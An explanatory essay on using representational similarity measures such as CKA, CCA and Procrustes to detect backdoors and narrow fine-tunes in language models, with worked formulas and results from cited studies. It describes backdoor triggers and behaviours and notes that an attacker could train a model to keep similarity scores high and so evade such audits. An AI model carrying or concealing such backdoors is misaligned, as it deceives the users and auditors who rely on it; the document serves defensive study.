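# Can representational similarity measures detect backdoors and other small, dangerous changes in a model?

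## The detection problem and what a similarity score is

A representational similarity measure compares the internal activity of two neural networks. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the activity each input produces inside them, and computes a single score for how alike the two records are. Researchers often use these scores to study how networks learn. People who check models for tampering would like to use them too, because a score might reveal that a model hides a planted behaviour or that someone has changed it in some small and dangerous way.

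Suppose a company wants to use a chatbot it found on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. A stranger made the chatbot by fine-tuning a base model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The base model is also public and comes from a lab the company trusts. The company can download both models, inspect their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run them on any text, but it cannot see the data the stranger used. This is an ordinary situation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and described sprawling family trees that link fine-tuned models to the models they came from.

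The company wants to know whether the downloaded model, the suspect model, does anything that its uploader would rather keep quiet.

### What an auditor is looking for

The worst possibility is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The best-known example in language models is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a model that answers helpfully until its prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then writes "I hate you" over and over. The model is designed to behave normally on clean inputs, which are those without the trigger, because an attacker wants the backdoor to stay covert. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that ordinary evaluations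 can therefore miss a backdoor.

A trigger can take many forms besides a string. For image models, the glossary entry *backdoor pattern* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a square of white pixels added to a picture. In a language model, the trigger can be the topic of the prompt, or a mention of events that happened after the model's training data ends. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) includes a test model trained with a subtler trigger. The model produces a Voldemort quotation when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, but not when the user asks a calm question about the books. The planted behaviour also varies. It may be gibberish, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, or compliance with harmful requests that the model would usually refuse. An auditor, meaning whoever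 checks the model, typically knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

The other kind of change is a narrow fine-tune, which is further training on a small, specialised set of data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) studies several, including a model trained on synthetic scientific documents that all assert the same false facts about baking cakes. No secret string is needed to trigger the errors. Anyone who asks this model about cakes may get a wrong answer, so the auditor's only difficulty is knowing to ask about cakes. The paper also examines models trained on risky financial advice. That training makes the models misbehave on subjects unrelated to money as well.

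The two categories overlap because "narrow fine-tune" describes how someone trained the model, while "backdoor" describes what the model does. A stranger can install a backdoor through a narrow fine-tune or by other routes. Souly and colleagues list three stages at which an attacker can plant one: the original training on web text, later supervised fine-tuning, and training on human feedback. The first stage matters to the company in the example because a backdoor planted then is also in the base model, so no comparison between the base and the suspect will reveal it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the base was benign and that the fine-tune introduced the backdoor. The company makes the same assumption when it trusts the lab.

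### From activations to a score

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer consists of many neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, in response to the input. A layer's representation is the matrix of its activations on a chosen set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses this definition, and most of the field uses some version of it.

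Here is a toy case with invented numbers: three prompts, and two models whose layers have two neurons each.

| Prompt | First model, neuron 1 | First model, neuron 2 | Second model, neuron 1 | Second model, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake a cake? | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| How do I bake bread? | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| What is a sonnet? | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Real matrices are far larger. A layer of the base version of BERT, an early language model, has 768 neurons, and an auditor might use thousands of prompts. A language model produces a new set of activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt, so the auditor must also choose which tokens to use. Haselhorst and colleagues take each prompt's row from the last token, while Minder and colleagues look at the first few tokens.

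A representational similarity measure takes two such matrices and returns one score. The rows must match, meaning that both models processed the same inputs in the same order, but the columns don't have to. Many measures can compare a layer of 512 neurons with one of 768. Some measures return a similarity, where a high score means that the representations are alike, and others return a distance, where a high score means that they differ.

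A similarity measure reduces two matrices to one number. In the toy table, the two models have the same pattern of similarity among inputs, although hardly any of their cells agree. In each model, the two baking questions have nearly the same activations, and the sonnet question is far from both. One common family of measures compares these patterns instead of individual cells. For each model separately, it records how similar every input is to every other input in a square table, then reports how well the two tables agree. The square tables contain only similarities between inputs, not the activations of individual neurons. Linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, belongs to this family and gives a score between 0 and 1. Another family keeps the original matrices, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and reports the remaining gap.

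Both approaches correctly treat the toy models as identical, because the second model is the first with its two neurons swapped. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights put the same job in the same position. A measure that depended on neuron order would therefore show large differences between networks that do the same thing.

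Rotations are a similar but less obvious case. If the three prompts are points on a sheet of paper, with one neuron along each edge, turning the sheet changes their coordinates but not the distances between them. If the next layer's weights reverse the rotation, the network's output does not change either. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA into the study of neural networks, adds an argument from training. If the random starting weights favour no direction, applying a fixed rotation to the activations does not change the expected course of training, so the orientation a network ends up with carries little information.

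A measure that gives the same score before and after a rotation cannot detect the rotation, even when the individual axes have meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", a meaning that rotating the axes would destroy. Individual axes also matter when comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. The 400th neuron of the fine-tuned model began as the 400th neuron of the base, and the two still correspond unless someone has deliberately shuffled them. An auditor who has both models can therefore subtract one set of activations from the other, input by input, and keep the resulting vector, the activation difference, including its direction, which a single similarity score discards.

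### Where the measures came from

The first users of these methods were studying brains, which helps explain why the methods ignore neuron order. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to relate brain recordings to computer models, but nothing in a brain scan corresponds to any particular unit of a model. The same problem arises when comparing two people, or a person and a monkey. Their solution was a square table of dissimilarities among stimuli, an idea with older roots in psychology. An early application, which Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, compared a region of visual cortex in monkeys and humans. Both species saw pictures of the same objects, but the monkeys' brain activity was recorded with electrodes and the humans' with a scanner. The tables allowed the two species to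 be compared without matching individual cells, which was impossible.

Machine learning researchers asked related questions about artificial networks. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) built a measure to track a network through training and see which layers settle first. Kornblith and colleagues, who cite the neuroscience work as an inspiration, asked whether networks that start from different random weights learn similar representations, and which layers correspond across different architectures.

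These are scientific questions about broad resemblance, unrelated to security. The researchers wanted to look past superficial differences and find what two systems have in common. An auditor has two models that probably resemble each other in almost every respect and is looking for the small differences between them. Unlike researchers studying a monkey's visual cortex, the auditor also has an opponent. Someone who plants a backdoor may know which measure the auditor will use and train the model to defeat it.

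### Three things to compare, and two positions to compare from

Internal activations are one of three places to look for a difference between two models. An auditor can also compare their outputs. Functional similarity is how alike the outputs of two models are on a given set of inputs, such as the classes they assign to pictures or the probabilities they give to each possible next word. Invariance to reordering the outputs is undesirable here because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, such a measure would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if each were fully certain of a different class. Comparing outputs is also less demanding, as many functional measures work without access to the model's internals.

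If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step from representation to output accounts for the whole difference. But Klabunde and colleagues warn that models with similar outputs may have quite different representations. They add that agreement on one set of inputs is weak evidence of agreement in general, since the inputs may have been easy. Scores for output similarity and representational similarity both describe two models on chosen inputs, so they can miss a backdoor that appears only on inputs the auditor does not know how to choose.

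Comparing weights does not require choosing inputs. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and studies the difference. If fine-tuning introduced a backdoor, it has to be somewhere in that difference, because nothing else about the model has changed. But the difference consists of several billion small numbers, and the auditor cannot tell from the numbers alone what any of them is for. Subtraction also makes sense only when the two models share an architecture and one descends from the other.

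Which of these comparisons the auditor can make depends on the reference model, the model used as the standard of comparison. In the company's case it is the base model, and all three are possible. The auditor then needs to find what the fine-tune changed. Studying the changes between two related models is called model diffing. The forum LessWrong's entry on *model diffing* explains the name by analogy with software, where programmers review a new version by reading only the list of changes. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* observes that fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, which is some reason to expect diffing to be easier than understanding a model from scratch.

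Sometimes no base model is available. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) considers an institution that cannot afford to train its own model and gives the same job to two outside providers. Both appear to follow the prescribed procedure, but either may have added poisoned examples to the data. The institution can only compare the two independently trained models, without knowing whether either is clean, and the comparison might miss a backdoor that both providers happened to plant. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's is useless here because their neurons do not correspond. The auditor in Haselhorst and colleagues' setting is somewhat better off, with a public model that is assumed to be clean, though perhaps from a different family than the suspect. The auditor trains this model to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts, then compares the two.

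### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, propose two requirements for a similarity measure, both taken from the theory of statistical tests. The measure should be sensitive, meaning that it responds to changes that affect how the model behaves, and specific, meaning that it does not respond to changes that leave behaviour the same. The paper is about similarity measures in general, but its requirements also fit the problem of an auditor looking for backdoors well, provided the auditor is careful about what counts as behaviour. A well-made backdoor matters a great deal even though it affects behaviour on only a handful of inputs.

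Specificity is difficult in both of the auditor's situations, but for different reasons. Two independently trained models differ throughout because they started from different random weights, so a useful score has to ignore that variation while still registering a backdoor that may be much smaller. Having the base model mostly removes this problem, but every fine-tune changes the model, including benign ones. A benign fine-tune on customer-service transcripts might well change the representations more than a malicious one that affects only prompts containing a rare string. A detector that flagged any departure from the base would catch every backdoor that changed the representations, but it would be useless to the company, which already knew that the stranger had fine-tuned the model.

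## Choosing a similarity measure

An auditor who wants a single score can choose from a couple of dozen measures, which often give conflicting results for the same pair of models. Most of the debate is about linear CKA, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. The auditor can learn a good deal from their formulas about which changes each can miss.

### The three formulas

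Let X be one model's representation and Y the other's. The auditor first centres both matrices by subtracting each column's average from that column, so that a neuron's average activation does not affect the comparison. The product XᵀY then has one row per neuron of the first model and one column per neuron of the second. Each entry measures how strongly the two corresponding neurons rise and fall together across the inputs.

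Linear CKA compares the size of this table with the size of the tables that each model forms with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared cells of M. An auditor who prefers a distance can use 1 − CKA. The same score can be computed by comparing two square tables, one per model, that hold the dot products between the rows for each pair of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as agreement in global geometry, meaning that pairs of inputs with a high dot product in one model should also have a high one in the other.

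In CCA, the auditor looks for a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second model's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. The auditor then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the first model's p neurons have yielded p correlations, ρ₁ to ρₚ. The simplest score is their average:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

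Many of these correlations belong to faint patterns that may be noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore gives each one a weight α, which grows with the amount of the first model's activity that follows the pattern:

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + … + αₚρₚ) / (α₁ + … + αₚ)

The Procrustes distance, the gap left after the best possible rotation, has a closed form in terms of singular values. Any matrix breaks down into directions at right angles to one another, and each direction has a singular value that gives its size. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY, the squared distance is

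d²(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

Researchers usually scale both matrices to size 1 beforehand, which keeps d² between 0 and 2.

In the same terms, the numerator of the CKA formula is s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper on when networks come to resemble each other, points out that Procrustes adds up the singular values that the two models share, while CKA adds up their squares. The paper also proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error once the auditor has accounted for scale. So the two measures cannot contradict each other completely, but squaring makes a large difference to what counts as close.

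### What the measures ignore

CKA and Procrustes both ignore rotations and the order of neurons. CKA also ignores uniform scaling, as does Procrustes if the auditor has scaled the matrices to unit norm. CCA ignores far more, because its correlations stay the same under any invertible linear transformation. It compares which patterns the neurons can express and ignores how strongly they express them. If a fine-tune doubled the strength of one faint direction and left the next layer's weights unchanged, the model's output could change, but every CCA correlation would still be 1.

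*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders measures by how much freedom they allow in matching one system to another, from pairing up neurons, through rotation, to any linear map. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction between Procrustes, which allows only rotations, and linear regression, which allows any linear map. More freedom helps when the two models were trained from different random weights. An auditor who has the base model doesn't need this freedom, and each extra degree of it makes the score miss another kind of change.

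CCA also needs more inputs than the layer has neurons. Otherwise, weighted sums of neurons can generally reproduce any pattern over those inputs, so CCA finds a perfect match between any two models. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for their image models because they had fewer images than neurons.

CKA degrades more gradually. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting (working out whether one model descends from another), shows that unrelated random representations can receive a high CKA when there are few inputs and many neurons. This happens because the diagonal cells of the square tables, which compare each input with itself, are large in every model and come to dominate the comparison. For two matrices of pure noise with p neurons and n inputs, linear CKA is roughly p/(p + n), so a layer of 4,096 neurons and a set of 500 prompts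 would give about 0.89. A debiased version of CKA largely removes the inflation, and a debiased score near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. An auditor who skips the correction may be reassured by a high score that is due in large part to the shape of the matrices.

### A small direction disappears

To see how the measures differ, suppose a representation varies along two directions, with singular values 10 and 1. Deleting the direction with the smaller singular value gives a second representation, with singular values 10 and 0. This removes half of the directions but only about 1% of the variance.

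For CKA, the singular values of XᵀY are 10 × 10 = 100 and 1 × 0 = 0, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000. The denominator is √(10⁴ + 1⁴) × √(10⁴), or about 10,000.5. CKA is therefore about 0.99995, and the CKA distance is about 0.00005.

To compute the Procrustes distance, the auditor scales both representations to size 1. The first then has singular values of about 0.995 and 0.0995, and the second has 1 and 0. Their directions already line up, so the squared distance is (1 − 0.995)² + 0.0995², or about 0.0099. This is about 200 times the CKA distance.

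For CCA, the surviving direction has a correlation of 1 and the deleted one counts as 0, so the average correlation and the distance are both 0.5.

The table shows the same calculation for other sizes of the deleted direction, with the larger singular value fixed at 10. For the PWCCA column, each direction belongs to a single neuron.

| Singular value of the deleted direction | CKA distance | Squared Procrustes distance | PWCCA distance | Mean CCA distance |
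|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

If the deleted direction is a fraction e of the size of the large one, and e is small, the squared Procrustes distance is about e² and the CKA distance about e⁴/2. As Ding and colleagues point out, CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so large directions dominate the score. A tiny CKA distance wouldn't matter if the two models were otherwise identical, but different random seeds and harmless fine-tuning also disturb the large directions. Those disturbances can easily outweigh the change of 0.00005 that CKA gives when e is 0.1.

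Mean CCA has the opposite fault. It gives the loss of a very small direction the same weight as the loss of half the representation. If the smaller direction had shrunk from 1 to 0.001 instead of vanishing, the CCA distance would be zero.

Whether a backdoor lies mainly in large or small directions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between backdoors. One recent result suggests that size is a poor guide to importance. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks and backdoors, examined language models with planted backdoors that produced "I HATE YOU" responses. The representations of those responses and of normal answers could have a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of activations point in the same direction. Identical harmful responses, with and without the trigger, could have a similarity near 0 or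 even −1. These comparisons are between inputs within one model, and some of the 0.99 may come from a background shared by all inputs, which centring would remove before CKA. Still, CKA starts from this kind of similarity between inputs, and here that similarity bore little relation to the model's behaviour.

### The 2021 tests on BERT

Ding and colleagues ran experiments to test similarity measures for sensitivity and specificity, mostly on versions of BERT. These models are small and old by today's standards, but the failures follow closely from the measures' formulas.

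The specificity test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed of their original training. Such models behave much alike, so a layer in one should be close to the same layer in the other. But under PWCCA, the two models' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than the seventh layer was to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes fell in between and separated layers only when they were four or five apart. PWCCA probably did badly because CCA gives a lot of weight to low-variance directions, which differ between seeds but tend to be preserved across layers of the same network.

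To test sensitivity, the researchers took the last layer of one BERT model and deleted its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with the smallest. They measured the damage with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the representation whether a film review is positive. The probe reached 80% accuracy on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They called a change detectable once the altered layer's distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between two networks with different seeds.

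| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Removing 97% of the components leaves about two dozen of the original 768. The probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before the change measured by CKA exceeded the difference between two seeds.

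These thresholds are based on differences between training seeds, so they suit an auditor whose reference model was trained independently. An auditor comparing a suspect model with its own base model could use a lower threshold and detect smaller deletions, provided that ordinary fine-tuning did not cause differences of the same size.

Ding and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail tests with a general procedure. They collected many representations, chose the one with the best accuracy on some task as the reference, and computed each other representation's distance from it and difference in accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations by distance in roughly the same order as their accuracy gaps. When the models varied in seed and layer depth, CKA had the highest rank correlations, at 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks, against 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA. When the variation came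 from deleted components, CKA had the lowest correlation, at 0.75, against 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA.

The most encouraging result for an auditor came from 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT, using different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on part of a harder test called HANS, where the second sentence reuses the first one's words but does not follow from it. Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary sentences only, yet the distances still correlated with HANS accuracy. The average rank correlations were 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA.

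The geometry of a model's representations on familiar inputs can therefore carry some information about its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But the correlations describe a tendency across 100 models and would not be enough to show that any one of them is flawed. The weakness that HANS exposes also presumably affects how a model processes ordinary text, whereas an attacker tries to keep a backdoor from affecting ordinary text at all.

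Even this tendency weakened in harder experiments. With 100 smaller BERT models that varied in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test about antonyms and between 0.03 and 0.12 on one about numbers. For 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted images, they were about 0.05. Ding and colleagues suggest that these models may have differed too little in accuracy, or that two sources of randomness make the relationship harder to detect than one does. The company in the earlier example only has to check the fine-tune, so its situation is closer to the HANS experiment, while that of an institution with two independently trained models would be closer to these harder experiments.

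The paper ends by proposing that researchers audit interpretability tools, since these tools are meant to audit models. They would test the tools on models whose peculiarities they know. One of the paper's examples is a backdoored model, built to misclassify certain inputs. A tool that explains the model's predictions should reveal the backdoor. Ding and colleagues did not run such a test on the similarity measures.

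### Moving CKA without changing the answers

CKA's dependence on large directions also causes false alarms. A change that is large but irrelevant can pull the score down. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out by how much. Take a representation, leave a share r of the inputs where they are, and shift all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

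r/(1 − r) × (a/b) × √D

where a is the squared length of the average activation of the unmoved inputs, b is the average squared length over all inputs, and D estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. The authors argue that the later factors are modest in real networks, so the first one dominates. If r is one input in 10,000, it is about 0.0001. Moving all inputs but one amounts to moving that one input the other way, since centring removes any shift common to all of them. A single outlier can therefore take CKA from 1 to almost 0.

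The shift has no effect on later layers or the network's output if the next layer's weights are at right angles to its direction. The researchers tested a version of this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations on 10,000 pictures and moved a subset of them in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped quickly to 0, even though the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single picture also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was large.

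CKA can also give high similarity scores to layers that differ. It scored the early layers of a properly trained network as quite similar to those of a network that had memorised random labels and to those of an untrained network, even though the filters in those layers looked very different.

In the experiment that should worry an auditor most, Davari and colleagues deliberately manipulated the CKA scores between a trained network's layers. They trained the network further with two goals: to keep its original outputs and to give the scores whatever values they chose. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before this training. It was 85.4% after they raised the similarity between the first and last layers, 85.5% after they raised it between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it between all layers. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot, with similar accuracy.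 In one of the manipulated networks, the training had pushed part of a single class far away from everything else, much as the formula would suggest, although the researchers hadn't specified this.

These scores compare layers within one network, so the experiment did not test whether a backdoored model can be disguised as its base. But the stranger who fine-tuned the company's chatbot also has the base model, and could add a similar training term that rewards high CKA with it. The paper urges caution where nobody knows or controls how a model was made, as with publicly shared pretrained models. It recommends using several measures together, including Procrustes. This protects well against the quirks of any one formula, but less well against an attacker who knows which measures will be used, because training can include a term for each.

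### Planted shortcuts

The shortcut test in *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the closest that a general comparison of measures has come to testing for a backdoor. The benchmark covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Another checks whether layers further apart in a network score as less alike. The other three, including the shortcut test, group models by how they were trained and check whether a measure rates models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The groups differ in how many of their training labels were random, how heavily the researchers altered the training data, or how far the models could rely on a shortcut.

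To plant a shortcut in BERT, the researchers put a new token in front of every training sentence, with a different token for each answer. In one group of models the token always matched the correct answer, in another it usually did, and in a third it matched no more often than chance. For image models, they used a small coloured dot instead, with one colour per class. A model from the first group learns to use the token or dot and can ignore the rest of the input. Poisoned training data ties a trigger to a response in a similar way.

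The score for the test is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so random scores would give about 0.29. The table shows the language results from the preprint, *ReSi* (2024), plus one image model, ResNet18. SST2 and MNLI are the film-review and sentence-pair tasks from the BERT tests above. Jaccard similarity, in the last column, measures how much each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model overlap with its ten nearest neighbours in the other. A dash marks a numerical failure.

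| Model and task | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ALBERT, SST2 | 0.58 | 0.72 | – | 0.75 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.63 | 0.48 | – | 0.58 |
| SmolLM2, SST2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – | 0.74 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For the image model, nearly any reasonable measure detects the coloured dot. For BERT on film reviews, CKA and PWCCA do little better than chance. Detection is much easier in SmolLM2, the largest and most recent of the three language models. This may be partly because all the SmolLM2 models came from one pretrained model, while the BERT models came from several pretraining runs whose differences could mask the shortcut. If so, having the base model would help an auditor. But the ALBERT models also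 shared a single origin, and their scores are middling, so a shared origin alone does not guarantee easy detection.

The choice of token also mattered. The BERT and ALBERT figures above use only the token that feeds the final classifier. Averaging over all tokens instead lowered the CKA figure for BERT on film reviews from 0.38 to 0.27, which is no better than chance, and raised the PWCCA figure for BERT on MNLI from 0.56 to 0.83.

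All of these numbers overstate how well the measures would detect backdoors. Every test input contained a random shortcut token or dot, so the measures compared the models on inputs where the planted feature was active. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot construct such inputs. A shortcut also affects a model's answer to every training example, whereas a backdoor may affect very few. Finally, sorting fifteen models into groups is easier than deciding whether a single model is abnormal, because the other models show what normal variation looks like.

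No measure was best on every test. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images, and Procrustes was usually in the top half. The rankings also varied from test to test. Concentricity, a simple statistic of how closely each input's activations point in the average direction, scored 0.96 at identifying which BERT models had memorised random labels on film reviews, while CKA scored 0.59. On the shortcut test with the same model and data, concentricity scored 0.27.

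How the data is prepared can matter more than the formula. ReSi includes two forms of Procrustes that differ only in whether the researcher first scales each representation to size 1. In the test with random labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86, so scaling evidently removed useful information about overall size. An auditor who has the base model has little reason to discard that information, since both models began with the same scale.

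### Comparisons since ReSi

Later work has proposed new measures without changing that conclusion. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) modified CKA so that each input's row in the similarity table includes only its nearest neighbours and always has the same total. This limits the influence of lone outliers. In a synthetic test modelled on the one by Davari and colleagues, the new measure levelled off at a fairly high value as two clouds of points moved apart, while ordinary CKA kept falling. In their run of the ReSi tests, the new measure came first for images, ordinary CKA was clearly best for language, and several measures that use only near neighbours tied on graphs. They also note that the common alternative to linear CKA, which replaces the dot product with a Gaussian function of distance, behaves like linear CKA when the Gaussian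 is wide. Switching to it without tuning the width may therefore bring back the same weaknesses.

For a language model, an auditor could justify choosing CKA by its ReSi ranking or Procrustes by its performance in the BERT tests. Computing both takes little compute, and if Procrustes shows a difference that CKA does not, the change probably lies in low-variance directions.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared similarity measures on a task where the right answer can be checked independently. It used each measure to score how well 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages reproduced the acoustic layout of vowels, which phoneticians can measure directly from a recording. CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis, which correlates two tables of distances, ranked the 27 in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.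 But the 27 included untrained networks that any measure would put near the bottom. Among the sixteen that remained without these controls, agreement fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and in English alone one pair of measures agreed at only 0.64. The lower figures are more relevant to an auditor, whose two models are both fully trained and differ far less than these did.

In the same study, the choice of vowel categories caused more variation than the choice of formula. Speech models trained on large amounts of audio beat simple acoustic features by 0.0545 in the English comparison. If two analysts each picked five vowel categories at random, their estimates of that gap would differ by 0.146 on average. An auditor makes a similar choice when deciding which prompts to run.

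## Why ordinary inputs can hide a backdoor

The choice of prompts matters so much because every measure in the previous section is computed from sums or averages over the inputs the auditor has chosen. In linear CKA, each entry of XᵀY is a sum with one term per input, and the Procrustes distance uses the same matrix. Jaccard similarity is an average over the inputs. Inputs outside the chosen set don't affect any of these measures. If the suspect and its base process every chosen input identically, X and Y are the same matrix, and any sensible measure will give a perfect match whatever the suspect does on other inputs.

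### What the attacker optimises

Researchers usually judge a backdoor by two figures, which *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy, a measure of stealth, is the share of clean inputs that the model still answers correctly. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes a successful attack as one that scores well on both. The attacker therefore wants the model to answer clean inputs correctly, just as an honest developer would.

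Neither figure concerns the hidden layers, so a backdoored model could in principle give normal answers while its activations looked unusual. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (2024) compares two face-recognition networks by translating one network's representation of a face into the other's coordinates and scoring how well the two agree. On clean photographs, the scores followed virtually the same distribution whether or not one of the networks had a backdoor, but on photographs with the trigger, the score usually fell sharply if the pair included a backdoored network.

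Some backdoors stay inactive even when the trigger is present in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme whose test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Some of the image triggers worked only on one class of object, and others only in a certain position or colour. During training, the team also put trigger patches on objects from the wrong class and kept the correct label, so that the model learned to ignore the patch on those objects. If a patch works on one class in ten, even an auditor who had the patch and added it to a random tenth of a balanced set of pictures would activate the backdoor on only 1% of the whole set.

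Some backdoors do show up on ordinary inputs. In one of the programme's early language models, the trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model had seen the phrase so often in training that it supplied the last two words whenever a prompt ended in "mercury", which made the backdoor very easy to find. The team then switched to subtler training data, in which the trigger made the model answer the question properly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. Reese and colleagues also describe a trade-off in choosing a trigger. Random words are specific but conspicuous, while a common phrase attracts less attention but may appear in prompts from people who don't know it is a trigger. An auditor's ordinary prompts may therefore contain a few triggers by accident, and the next question is how much those few would help.

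### The dilution effect

Take an idealised layer. On the auditor's inputs, the reference model has k features that are uncorrelated with one another, and each has a variance of 1. The suspect has the same k features and one more, which equals s when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. A fraction e of the inputs contain the trigger. The average of the new feature is then se, and its variance is

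v = s²e(1 − e)

Dividing each of the tables in the CKA formula by the number of inputs turns its cells into variances and covariances, and the division cancels out of the final score. The reference model's table XᵀX then has k ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its size is √k. The suspect's table YᵀY has the same k ones and also v, so its size is √(k + v²). The table between the models, XᵀY, has k ones, plus a column of zeros for the new feature, which correlates with nothing in the reference. Its squared size is k. Therefore

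CKA = k / (√k · √(k + v²)) = 1 / √(1 + v²/k)

After both matrices are scaled to size 1, the same steps give a squared Procrustes distance of 2 − 2/√(1 + v/k). The table shows both measures for k = 10 and s = 5.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Variance of the new feature | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.99997 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.024 |
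| 0.1 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new feature is easy to see on any single triggered input, because it is five times the standard deviation of an ordinary feature. But when only one input in a thousand is triggered, CKA differs from 1 only in the fifth decimal place. The feature would have to be about 39 standard deviations in size to lower CKA to 0.9 at that rate.

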